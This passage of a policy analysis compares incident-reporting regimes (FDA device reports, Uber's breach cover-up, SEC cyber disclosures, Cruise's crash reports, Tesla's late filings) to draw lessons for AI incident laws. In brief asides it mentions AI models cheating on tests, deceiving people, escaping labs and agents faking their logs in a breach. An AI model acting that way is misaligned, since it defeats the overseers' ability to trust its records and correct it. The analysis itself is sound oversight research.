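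Those records include 176 deaths, 59 of which companies reported in summary even though they did not qualify for the exemption, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. Only eight of the 59 appeared to have been revised in later filings. The FDA said it had revoked some exemptions over repeated ineligible reports. Still, the 59 were a tiny share of the 5.7 million records, nearly all of which were in the hidden database with the FDA's permission.

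The replacement, the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, is narrower in that it covers only malfunctions, so companies must report each serious injury separately. Its summaries appear in MAUDE with the number of events they represent. But the program is also much wider, because more than 5,600 types of device, 87% of the total, are eligible and manufacturers don't have to ask first. The FDA still grants exemptions for data from registries, which MAUDE now marks with a code.

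### What carries over to AI

The summary programme resembles deemed compliance in the AI laws more than evasion, because companies used a route that the regulator had opened. The overworked agency opened it mainly to reduce the number of repetitive reports it had to read, rather than because of industry pressure, and the secrecy grew later as the programme expanded. A state that designates a federal AI rule could have equally good reasons and still learn less than it expected.

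AI incident reporting already has the secrecy that people objected to in the device programme. The public could request the hidden device reports under the Freedom of Information Act, although an answer could take two years. California, by contrast, exempts its AI incident reports from public-records requests. Lalani's and Everhart's studies would have been impossible under that rule unless Cal OES had done the work itself or given researchers access.

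Lalani's findings apply only partly to the American AI laws. A device maker that files a death as a malfunction has still filed a report, and a researcher can later find the word "died" in it. California, New York and Illinois each give all critical safety incidents the same ordinary deadline and recipient, so a developer gains little by choosing one category over another. It gains more by deciding that the event fits no category, because then it files no report for a researcher to search. The European Code of Practice is more like the device system because its deadlines depend on the harm. A study like Lalani's could work there if the AI Office allowed it.

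Classification is also likely to be harder for AI incidents. Device makers and the FDA agree on what a death is and argue only about whether the device contributed to it. In the Hugging Face case, people disagreed about whether the models had deceived anyone, and then about whether the deception had raised the risk of catastrophe. When a definition depends on judgments like these, honest mistakes should be more common and deliberate misclassification harder to prove.

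There will be too few AI incident reports for statistics to be useful. If AI developers misfiled reports at the 17% rate that Lalani found for deaths, an auditor who read ten reports would have about a 16% chance (0.83^10) of finding none misfiled. With only a handful of frontier developers, one company's habits could also determine the whole industry's rate, as BD's nearly did for late reports. Officials would learn more by examining individual cases closely, which requires access to a company's records.

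The FDA can inspect companies to look for missing reports. After inspecting the California facility of Beta Bionics, which makes an automated insulin system, it sent the company a warning letter that dealt partly with unreported adverse events, according to MedTech Dive. BD's backlog also came to light in connection with an inspection. Cal OES receives reports, but SB 53 gives it no comparable power to look for missing ones.

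A simpler improvement would be to record when the company learned of the event. Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to require that date in electronic reports, because so many lack a usable one. California requires AI developers to give the date of the incident but not the date they discovered it, even though the 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery. A company could still give a false date, but investigators would then have a specific statement to compare with its logs.

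If California widened its definitions to include near misses, Cal OES could soon receive large numbers of similar reports, as the FDA did before it created its summary route for medical devices. Summary filing might then make sense for behaviour that officials already understand, such as models cheating on tests. The FDA's experience suggests limiting summaries to events without injuries, publishing which types of event qualify and how many events each summary covers, and withdrawing the option from companies that include other events.

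## Company data breaches and the choice of disclosure form

Studies of medical-device reports found deaths reported in the wrong category but could not establish why companies had put them there. A criminal trial over a data breach at Uber, the ride-hailing company, produced evidence of motive, because prosecutors had accounts of what its security chief told his staff. Listed companies in the United States must now tell investors about serious cyber incidents. Their filings are public, so outsiders can count how often companies choose each disclosure item and see how the choice changed after the regulator commented on it.

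### How Uber turned a breach into research

In November 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over a breach from 2014. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer and a former federal prosecutor, testified under oath on 4 November about how the company protected its data. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say they had stolen a large amount of Uber's data and wanted money. They had taken records on about 57 million users and 600,000 driver's licence numbers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. They got in much as the 2014 hacker had, by finding login keys that Uber's developers had left in code.

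Like many companies, Uber ran a "bug bounty" programme, which pays outside researchers to report security flaws. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through this programme and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research and falsely stated that they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC or the affected drivers until November 2017, when a new chief executive discovered what had happened and made it public.

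A company normally has nothing to report when a friendly researcher finds a flaw, but the theft of licence numbers triggered state notification laws. Uber also had to tell the FTC, which had demanded information about any other unauthorised access to users' data. If relabelling the theft as a researcher's finding had worked, Uber would have had none of these duties.

Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", and that the story outside the security team was to be that "this investigation does not exist". These statements came out only through a criminal case. Such evidence distinguishes evasion from an honest mistake about a definition, because it shows that staff understood what an event was before they renamed it.

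Uber paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia over a data breach (D.C. Attorney General's Office, *AG Racine Reaches $148 Million Nationwide Settlement Over Uber Data Breach*). Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, called the company's cover-up of the breach "a blatant violation of the public's trust" (Insurance Journal, 2018). By comparison, California can fine an AI developer at most $1 million for one missed incident report.

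A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing someone else's serious crime. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison (Insurance Journal, *Ex-Uber Security Chief Gets No Prison Time for Hack Coverup*, 2023), but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*).

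### The appeal

Sullivan argued on appeal that the non-disclosure agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so he had no felony to conceal. A federal appeals court rejected this in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion in November. Judge McKeown (2025), in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, wrote that permission to enter a computer must exist at the moment of entry. She added that if companies could grant permission later, hackers could steal data and demand retroactive immunity as part of the ransom. In her view, an agreement really meant to legalise the access would also have described the incident accurately. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

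Sullivan was convicted of obstruction, which required a pending federal proceeding, and misprision, which required a felony by somebody else. An AI company's safety chief would not commit either crime just by sending California a late report. If the company's own model had carried out the intrusion, it isn't clear that any person would have committed a felony for the safety chief to conceal.

The court also left open whether an executive obstructs an investigation by withholding information that he personally has no duty to disclose. It upheld the conviction because the jury must also have found that Sullivan caused Uber to withhold information, and neither side disputed on appeal that Uber had a duty to provide it. That reasoning would be much harder to apply to an executive whose company had no duty to report. A narrow legal definition can therefore protect a company's executives as well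 as the company.

The secrecy also harmed another company. After Sullivan helped cover up the breach, the same hackers broke into Lynda.com, an online training company, and tried to ransom its data too.

### A deadline that starts with the company's decision

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a disclosure rule for cyber incidents in July 2023. Since 18 December 2023, most listed companies have had to disclose a material incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important events that can't wait for a regular report. A company must file within four business days of determining that the incident is material. The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely impact on the company.

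An incident is material if a reasonable investor would very likely care about it when deciding whether to buy or sell the company's shares. The SEC (2023) took this standard from Supreme Court cases and declined to replace it with a financial threshold, such as a percentage of revenue, because a breach can badly damage a company's reputation without crossing one.

Alternatively, a company may use Item 8.01, "Other Events", to tell investors about something that no other item requires it to disclose. This item has no deadline or prescribed content.

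Suppose a company discovers an intrusion on Monday 2 March. If its executives decide on Friday 6 March that the incident is material, the four-business-day deadline for filing falls on Thursday 12 March, ten days after discovery. If they decide on Friday 17 April, the deadline falls on Thursday 23 April, 52 days after discovery.

To limit this, the SEC requires companies to determine materiality "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. It had first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but companies objected that this would push them to decide before they knew enough. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include postponing a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, and extending internal deadlines for assessing an incident's severity. They also include waiting to learn the full extent of a breach when the company already knows that someone has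 taken large quantities of especially important data.

Several of these examples depend on whether a company departed from its usual practices, and the SEC said that following normal internal practices would suffice to show good faith. A company whose procedures had always been slow would therefore have a better defence than one that slowed them during an incident. However, the SEC also reminded companies to resolve doubts about materiality in favour of investors.

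The SEC made delay harder to detect when it dropped a proposed requirement for companies to state when they discovered an incident. The final rule requires them to describe only the material aspects of the incident's timing. California's form for AI incidents also does not require the discovery date.

The rule lets a company delay disclosure, normally for up to 120 days in total, if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The last 60 days require extraordinary circumstances and a national security risk.

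### What companies filed

Many early filers reported incidents under Item 1.05 before determining whether they were material, although the obvious worry had been that companies would put off that determination. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* notes that in many filings from the first five months, companies stated that they had not yet made it. Some even described the incident as not material, according to Mondaq's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Issues Additional Guidance*.

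Companies also filed quickly. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 disclosures by 48 companies from roughly the rule's first year and found that companies made 78% of them within eight days of discovering the incident. *Cyber Disclosure* (2024) reports that fewer than 10% of the disclosed incidents came with a description of a material impact. Such a review would not include companies that indefinitely delayed deciding whether an incident was material, or that wrongly decided it was immaterial and stayed silent.

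On 21 May 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that oversees company filings, asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had found to be material. He encouraged them to use a different item, such as 8.01, for other incidents, including those still under assessment. His statement was staff guidance and did not change the rule.

The most useful counts of what happened next come from Debevoise, a law firm that tallies the companies filing under each item. Its *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024) covers the rule's first months, and its *Lessons Learned* (2025) covers the first year. *Cyber Disclosure* (2025) gives the figures from the later review. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, published its own tally in *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). The latest figures are from Debevoise's May 2026 update, as reported by the compliance website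 ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

| Count | Period | Companies using Item 1.05 | Companies using Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debevoise | December 2023 to 28 March 2024 | 11 | Not given |
| Debevoise | December 2023 to 11 February 2025 | 26 | 28, counted only from 21 May 2024 |
| Greenberg Traurig | From April 2024 into 2025 | 15 | 26 |
| Debevoise, as reported by ComplianceHub.Wiki | December 2023 to 21 May 2026 | 29 | 50, with five companies using both items |

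Eleven companies used Item 1.05 in roughly the first 100 days and 15 more did in the next 320, so the rate fell from about 11 per 100 days to about five. Greenberg Traurig also counted 15 from April 2024 onward. Both firms found that companies used Item 8.01 much more often than Item 1.05 after the guidance.

The 2026 figures are harder to accept. If Debevoise counted the same way throughout, only three more companies used Item 1.05 in the 15 months after February 2025, and at most 22 more used Item 8.01. That would mean both kinds of disclosure became much rarer, which a shift from one item to the other can't explain. Companies may have become more comfortable not disclosing incidents, or Debevoise may have changed what it counts, and the second-hand figures aren't enough to tell which.

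### Obedience or convenience

The timing suggests that companies were mostly following the guidance rather than looking for the lightest option. Before the guidance, most of the known filers had chosen the mandatory item even when they had not found their incidents material and could have used Item 8.01 or waited. Jenner & Block's *The SEC's Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* presumes that they did so out of caution.

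Hunton's *An Update on the SEC's Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* found a handful of filings under Item 8.01 rather than Item 1.05 in the rule's first weeks, before any guidance. It says the companies' reasons for this choice were not immediately clear. But the filings contained about as much detail as Item 1.05 requires, so they don't look like attempts to disclose less.

Filing under Item 8.01 has advantages for a company. The company avoids declaring the incident material, a word that shareholders' lawyers are likely to notice. Debevoise also reports that SEC staff sent comment letters to several companies that had filed under Item 1.05. But Item 8.01 offers less extra legal protection than it appears to, because it is not one of the two Form 8-K items under which the SEC lets companies "furnish" information, a status that carries less liability.

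A company that uses Item 8.01 to disclose an incident whose materiality is undecided must still make that determination without unreasonable delay, according to a footnote in *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024). If the company finds the incident material, it must file under Item 1.05 within four business days of that determination.

A company could abuse the system by filing early under Item 8.01, getting credit for openness, and then never deciding whether the incident was material, or conveniently deciding that it was not. In the 2026 figures, only five of the 50 companies that used Item 8.01 also filed under Item 1.05. This could be because most of the incidents were minor or because companies were avoiding the word "material". A researcher could test these explanations by checking whether the other 45 later reported large losses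 from the same incidents in their annual reports or in court.

Since May 2024, official advice and companies' own convenience have favoured the same choice of form, so filing counts can't show which of the two explains that choice. The early filings are better evidence, and they suggest that companies follow the advice. A filing under Item 8.01 is also a poor example of forum shopping when the incident really is immaterial, because the law doesn't require companies to disclose it.

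### The penalties of October 2024 and the rule in 2026

In October 2024 the SEC penalised several companies for playing down breaches in their public statements. JD Supra's *2024 SEC Cybersecurity Rule Updates* notes that the year's enforcement cases concerned conduct from before the disclosure rule took effect, and that some commissioners dissented in high-profile ones. The penalties therefore show that a company can be punished for a misleadingly mild description of a breach, but not how the SEC would treat a late determination or the wrong choice of item.

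No such case had followed by May 2026, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, which predicts one in 2026 or 2027. The politics make that doubtful. Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting*, written shortly before Republicans took control of the commission in January 2025, noted that Republican commissioners had sometimes been sceptical of the SEC's approach to cyber enforcement. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2026) records that Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee urged the SEC to withdraw the rule in March 2025.

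The rule nonetheless appears to have remained in force through the summer of 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, republished in February, treats the four-day deadline as current law. In July the drug company Amgen filed under Item 1.05 after an intruder reached files containing patients' health information and proprietary data, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a data vendor. In August the clothing company Levi Strauss used Item 8.01 to report a theft of corporate information that it believed had not affected customers' data. Companies were still dividing incidents between the two items, but no enforcement case had yet tested what counts as unreasonable delay.

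Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported quickly but disclosed little more than the bare minimum, and that they made far fewer filings than one might have expected given the number of attacks.

### What AI regulators could borrow

Under New York's AI law, the reporting period can also start when a company makes a determination, but reasonable belief can start it too, and the law has no rule about how quickly the company must decide. The law's new office could adopt the SEC's examples almost unchanged, by stating that a developer may not postpone its safety committee's meeting, or lengthen its severity reviews once an incident has begun.

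The SEC's experience also supports allowing voluntary reports of incidents that a company has not yet classified. In the nine months after Gerding's statement, at least 28 companies voluntarily disclosed a cyber incident under Item 8.01. California could let frontier developers file a similar notice in doubtful cases, provided they still had to finish classifying the event.

AI regulators would start with less case law than securities regulators have, though. Judges have been deciding what is material to investors since the 1970s, and companies know to resolve doubts in investors' favour. The test in the state AI laws is whether deception shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk. No court has interpreted that phrase, and the laws contain no similar instruction for doubtful cases.

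The SEC's test also concerns harm to the company's shareholders. A breach that costs outsiders $10 million could be immaterial to a company with $50 billion in revenue unless it also threatened the company's reputation or brought lawsuits. An AI law has to protect people who own no shares in the developer, so a law that copied the SEC's test would miss many of the incidents it is meant to catch.

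The largest difference is probably that Form 8-K filings are public. Investors can read one within minutes, compare it with later news and sue if it misled them, and law firms can count the filings. If an AI developer called an incident minor in a confidential report to California, only the officials who received the report could compare it with later news.

California's deception category excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question, which gives a developer a reason to describe an unexpected incident afterwards as something its test was meant to provoke. McKeown's reasoning in the Uber judgment concerned a different statute and would not bind a court on this one, but it suggests that what a test was designed to elicit should depend on the plans that existed when it began. A developer could settle most such disputes by writing those plans down before testing.

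## Cruise's reports of one crash to several regulators

Uber hid its 2016 data breach for a year. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), contacted its regulators within hours of a serious crash in October 2023 but left out the worst part. Three authorities with different rules wanted the same facts about the crash, and California, New York, Illinois and the EU may soon want the same facts about a single AI incident.

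### One crash, three sets of rules

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, collects crash reports under a Standing General Order first issued in June 2021. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise describes the version in force in 2023. A company had to report a crash within one calendar day of receiving notice of it, update the report on the tenth day, and update it again by the fifteenth of the following month if it learned anything new and material. On the form, the company gives a written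 account of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, required less in writing. Cruise understood the DMV's narrative collision form to apply only to cars on a testing permit. This car was on a deployment permit, so Cruise filed only a form with insurance details. The DMV could still suspend a company's permit over an omission that put the public at unreasonable risk.

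The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the taxi service itself, required companies to send it every report that DMV rules demanded, at the same time as they sent it to the DMV. This rule did not require a narrative if the DMV didn't. But the CPUC also forbids companies to mislead it, and its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) interprets this as covering the omission of essential facts, even without intent.

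Cruise believed the DMV wanted more detail about crashes during testing than about crashes in commercial service. The EU's AI Act has the opposite gap, because it exempts testing before release.

### What each agency heard

The fullest account is the report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, written by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM had hired. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but no regulators. Stanford CIS (2024) also points out that the lawyers were still reviewing documents when they published and could not interview some staff, including people Cruise had laid off. The report quotes many messages that employees wrote at the time, so it is more reliable on what they knew than on why they acted as they did.

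At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise engineer wrote in a company-wide channel that the car had moved again after hitting the woman. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. In notes from a preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". The team still decided to play a 45-second video of the crash and wait for questions.

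| Agency | What happened on 3 October | When the agency received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | On a 10:30 a.m. video call, the video failed before the dragging, and Cruise did not mention it | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV | Cruise played a video at an 11:30 a.m. meeting but did not mention the dragging. The two sides dispute which video it was and how much of it played | 13 October at the latest |
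| CPUC | Cruise described the crash by telephone at about 12:30 p.m. and did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | On a 3:30 p.m. video call, the video played properly. Officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed it | 3 October, during the call |

The CPUC's account of the telephone call is harsher on Cruise than the company's own. In a sworn declaration attached to the California Public Utilities Commission (2023) order, an analyst stated that Cruise told her the car had stopped immediately, and that Cruise did not offer her any video. The Cruise employee who called her says he did offer it, and an internal Cruise comment from 10 October, written before the dispute began, supports him. A second analyst, Dilgassa (2023), declared that Cruise provided the video only in response to a formal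 data request. Cruise's written answer mentioned that the car had pulled over, but not that it had dragged anyone.

Cruise filed its first written report to NHTSA at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, well within the deadline, but the report did not mention the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it told Quinn Emanuel he had not known about the dragging, but a lawyer who proposed changes to the draft had attended the NHTSA call and knew the video had cut out before the car moved again. The edits changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian". The ten-day report repeated the account and said there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

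Some Cruise employees believed that the form required them to describe only the collision, not what the car did next. This narrow reading concerned what a report must contain rather than which events a company must report, and it was a poor one because the form explicitly asks for "post-crash" details. California's much shorter AI reporting form would leave a developer more room to read its content requirements narrowly.

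### The penalties

The DMV penalized Cruise long before anyone else did. On 24 October 2023, it suspended Cruise's permission to run cars without a human safety driver, partly because of how the car had behaved and partly because Cruise had not disclosed the second movement.

| Authority | Date | Payment | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV | October 2023 | None | Suspension of driverless operation |
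| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | Additional collision reports |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Two years of extra reporting and regular meetings, with an optional third year |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 | A three-year deferred prosecution agreement, including a safety compliance programme |

The payments total $2,112,500. The California Public Utilities Commission's (CPUC) share is $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld the full facts. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $112,500 or some other amount. The final figure is the maximum allowable penalty, as Claims Journal (2024) called it, under only one of the sections of law the CPUC cited. Another section allows up to $100,000 per offence, which would have come to $1.5 million for 15 days. Chiem (2024), in *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K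 Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*, reported the settlement's approval on 20 June. The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back* notes that Cruise had to model its new collision reports on the DMV's form, which seems to fill the gap for cars on a deployment permit.

Losing the permit probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines. Within days it paused driverless operations in every market, and it later recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles. In December it cut 24% of its staff. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left the company. SB 53 doesn't require AI developers to hold a permit that California could suspend, so a developer that filed a similarly incomplete report would face mainly fines and damage to its reputation. The emergency shutdown power that Governor Newsom's advisers proposed in November 2026 would be closer to the DMV's power to suspend a permit,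 though they intended it for dangerous models rather than bad reports.

It is unclear whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Its best argument was that Cruise was unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video if it was trying to hide the same facts from the DMV. However, two interviewees had heard second-hand that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and one of them recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

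Ten months after that report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). An admission in a negotiated agreement is weaker evidence than a verdict, because a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. But Cruise's admission is hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on bad internet connections and poor judgement.

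Cruise also reviewed its earlier reports to NHTSA and added missing details to four that covered other crashes, all at low speed and without severe injuries.

### How several regulators helped and hindered disclosure

Reporting to several agencies gave Cruise's staff reasons to leave things out. A company lawyer drafted an explanation for the gap in the first NHTSA report, arguing that Cruise had already shown the agency the video. The same lawyer later thought the 30-day report did not need to mention the dragging because a recall notice would soon describe it. Different employees also attended different meetings, and some saw the full video for the first time alongside the officials they were briefing. An AI developer with four or five filings to make could easily make the same assumption that another document covers a missing fact.

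But the involvement of several agencies also made the omission harder to sustain. In its suspension order, the DMV said it had learned of the second movement from another government agency, which it did not name. JNY Law's *What to Know* identifies the agency as NHTSA. This is plausible but unconfirmed, and the city departments had also seen the video. The CPUC learned at a meeting with the DMV on 11 October that the DMV was trying to get a longer video.

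The dragging would have become public even if the agencies had not talked to each other, because *Forbes* published a local politician's claim about it on 6 October. But their conversations revealed that Cruise had given some officials a fuller account than others, which contributed to the DMV's decision to suspend the permit. Regulators will find it harder to compare accounts of AI incidents because of the limits on sharing reports between states.

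Cruise could not choose between regulators, so it wasn't forum shopping. It also didn't give the fullest account to the friendliest agency. Its head of government affairs thought a city transport official was only looking for faults, and his team worried that the department would leak the video to the press, but staff showed it to the department anyway. This is only modest evidence of good faith, because the employees who argued for showing the video had not yet watched it and did not know what it contained.

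### NHTSA's Standing General Order and Tesla

The Standing General Order covers fully automated driving systems, such as Cruise's, and driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise, such as most of Tesla's. For automated systems, the version that applied to Cruise required companies to report a crash if it caused injury or property damage and the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. The 30-second window prevents a company from avoiding a report because the software switched itself off just before impact. An AI law could similarly cover harm that occurs after an agent finishes its task, such as damage done an hour later by code it left behind.

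In April 2025 NHTSA revised the requirements, including the thresholds for reporting (Carrier Management, 2025). Such a change can alter the number of reports without making the roads safer. Suppose companies must report all of their 100 crashes in a year, and the regulator then exempts crashes with less than $1,000 of damage and no injury, which make up 40% of the total. If the number of crashes stays the same, reports fall from 100 to 60. If crashes rise 25% to 125, with the same mix, reports still fall to 75, and someone reading only the totals would mistake that 25% drop for an improvement in safety.

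The solution is to apply the new definition to the old reports. In this example, 60 of the first year's crashes would have qualified, so the rise from 60 to 75 shows the real trend. California will have the opposite problem if it widens its definition of a critical safety incident. An increase from no reports to ten could mean that AI models had become more dangerous or that companies had started reporting events like the Hugging Face breach. Readers could tell the difference only if Cal OES's annual summaries counted the old and new categories separately.

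Late reports also distort the count by making recent months look safer than they were. NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's reporting on 19 August 2025 (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Its opening summary states that Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice. Tesla submitted many of them in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It told the agency that a data collection problem had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem.

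Tesla's explanation could matter legally, because the deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash, not from the crash itself. Tesla may have reported on time if the data reached its staff late, but if the data arrived and nobody processed it, Tesla probably had notice and missed the deadline. The repair of a single fault would easily explain the late reports that came in a batch, but it less obviously explains those that arrived on a rolling basis. AI developers could make a similar argument about incidents in test records that nobody has read.

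NHTSA's inquiry covers the cause and extent of the delays and Tesla's remedies. NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) on 25 September and wrote again under the same reference on 10 October. No findings or penalty appear to have become public since.

Tesla accounted for 2,308 of the more than 2,600 driver-assistance crashes that manufacturers had reported since 2021, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. Tesla is also the largest maker of partly automated cars in the United States, so this does not mean its cars are less safe. But if Tesla reports late, the national figures for recent months will be unreliable.

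### Incidents without witnesses

A crash on a city street leaves evidence that the company doesn't control. In San Francisco, bystanders looked under the car, and firefighters lifted it off the woman. NHTSA's investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians covered four incidents, two of which had appeared only on social media. Much of the agency's information also came from outside the company in a later investigation into possible traffic violations by Teslas, where it had 62 complaints and four media reports, along with 14 crash reports from Tesla. The complaints don't show that Tesla failed to report 62 crashes, because a driver can complain about a car that ran a red light without hitting anything.

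An incident inside an AI laboratory may have no outside witnesses. Even when a model gets out, its victims may not notice, as happened with two of Anthropic's breaches. Comparing reports would also be less useful than it was with Cruise, whose omissions came to light partly because different agencies had seen different things. If AI developers send every state the same text, comparing the copies won't reveal what was left out.

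A NHTSA official told Cruise that the agency had learned of the dragging from the video, which Cruise had sent an hour before filing a written report that omitted the dragging. The closest equivalent to that video for an AI incident would be the original logs of what the model did. California's form does not require them, and reading them would take much longer than watching a 45-second video. Agents can also fake their logs, as some did in the Hugging Face breach. Requiring developers to preserve the complete records and hand them over on request would probably be more practical than collecting them with every report, because officials could then check only the few reports that seemed incomplete.
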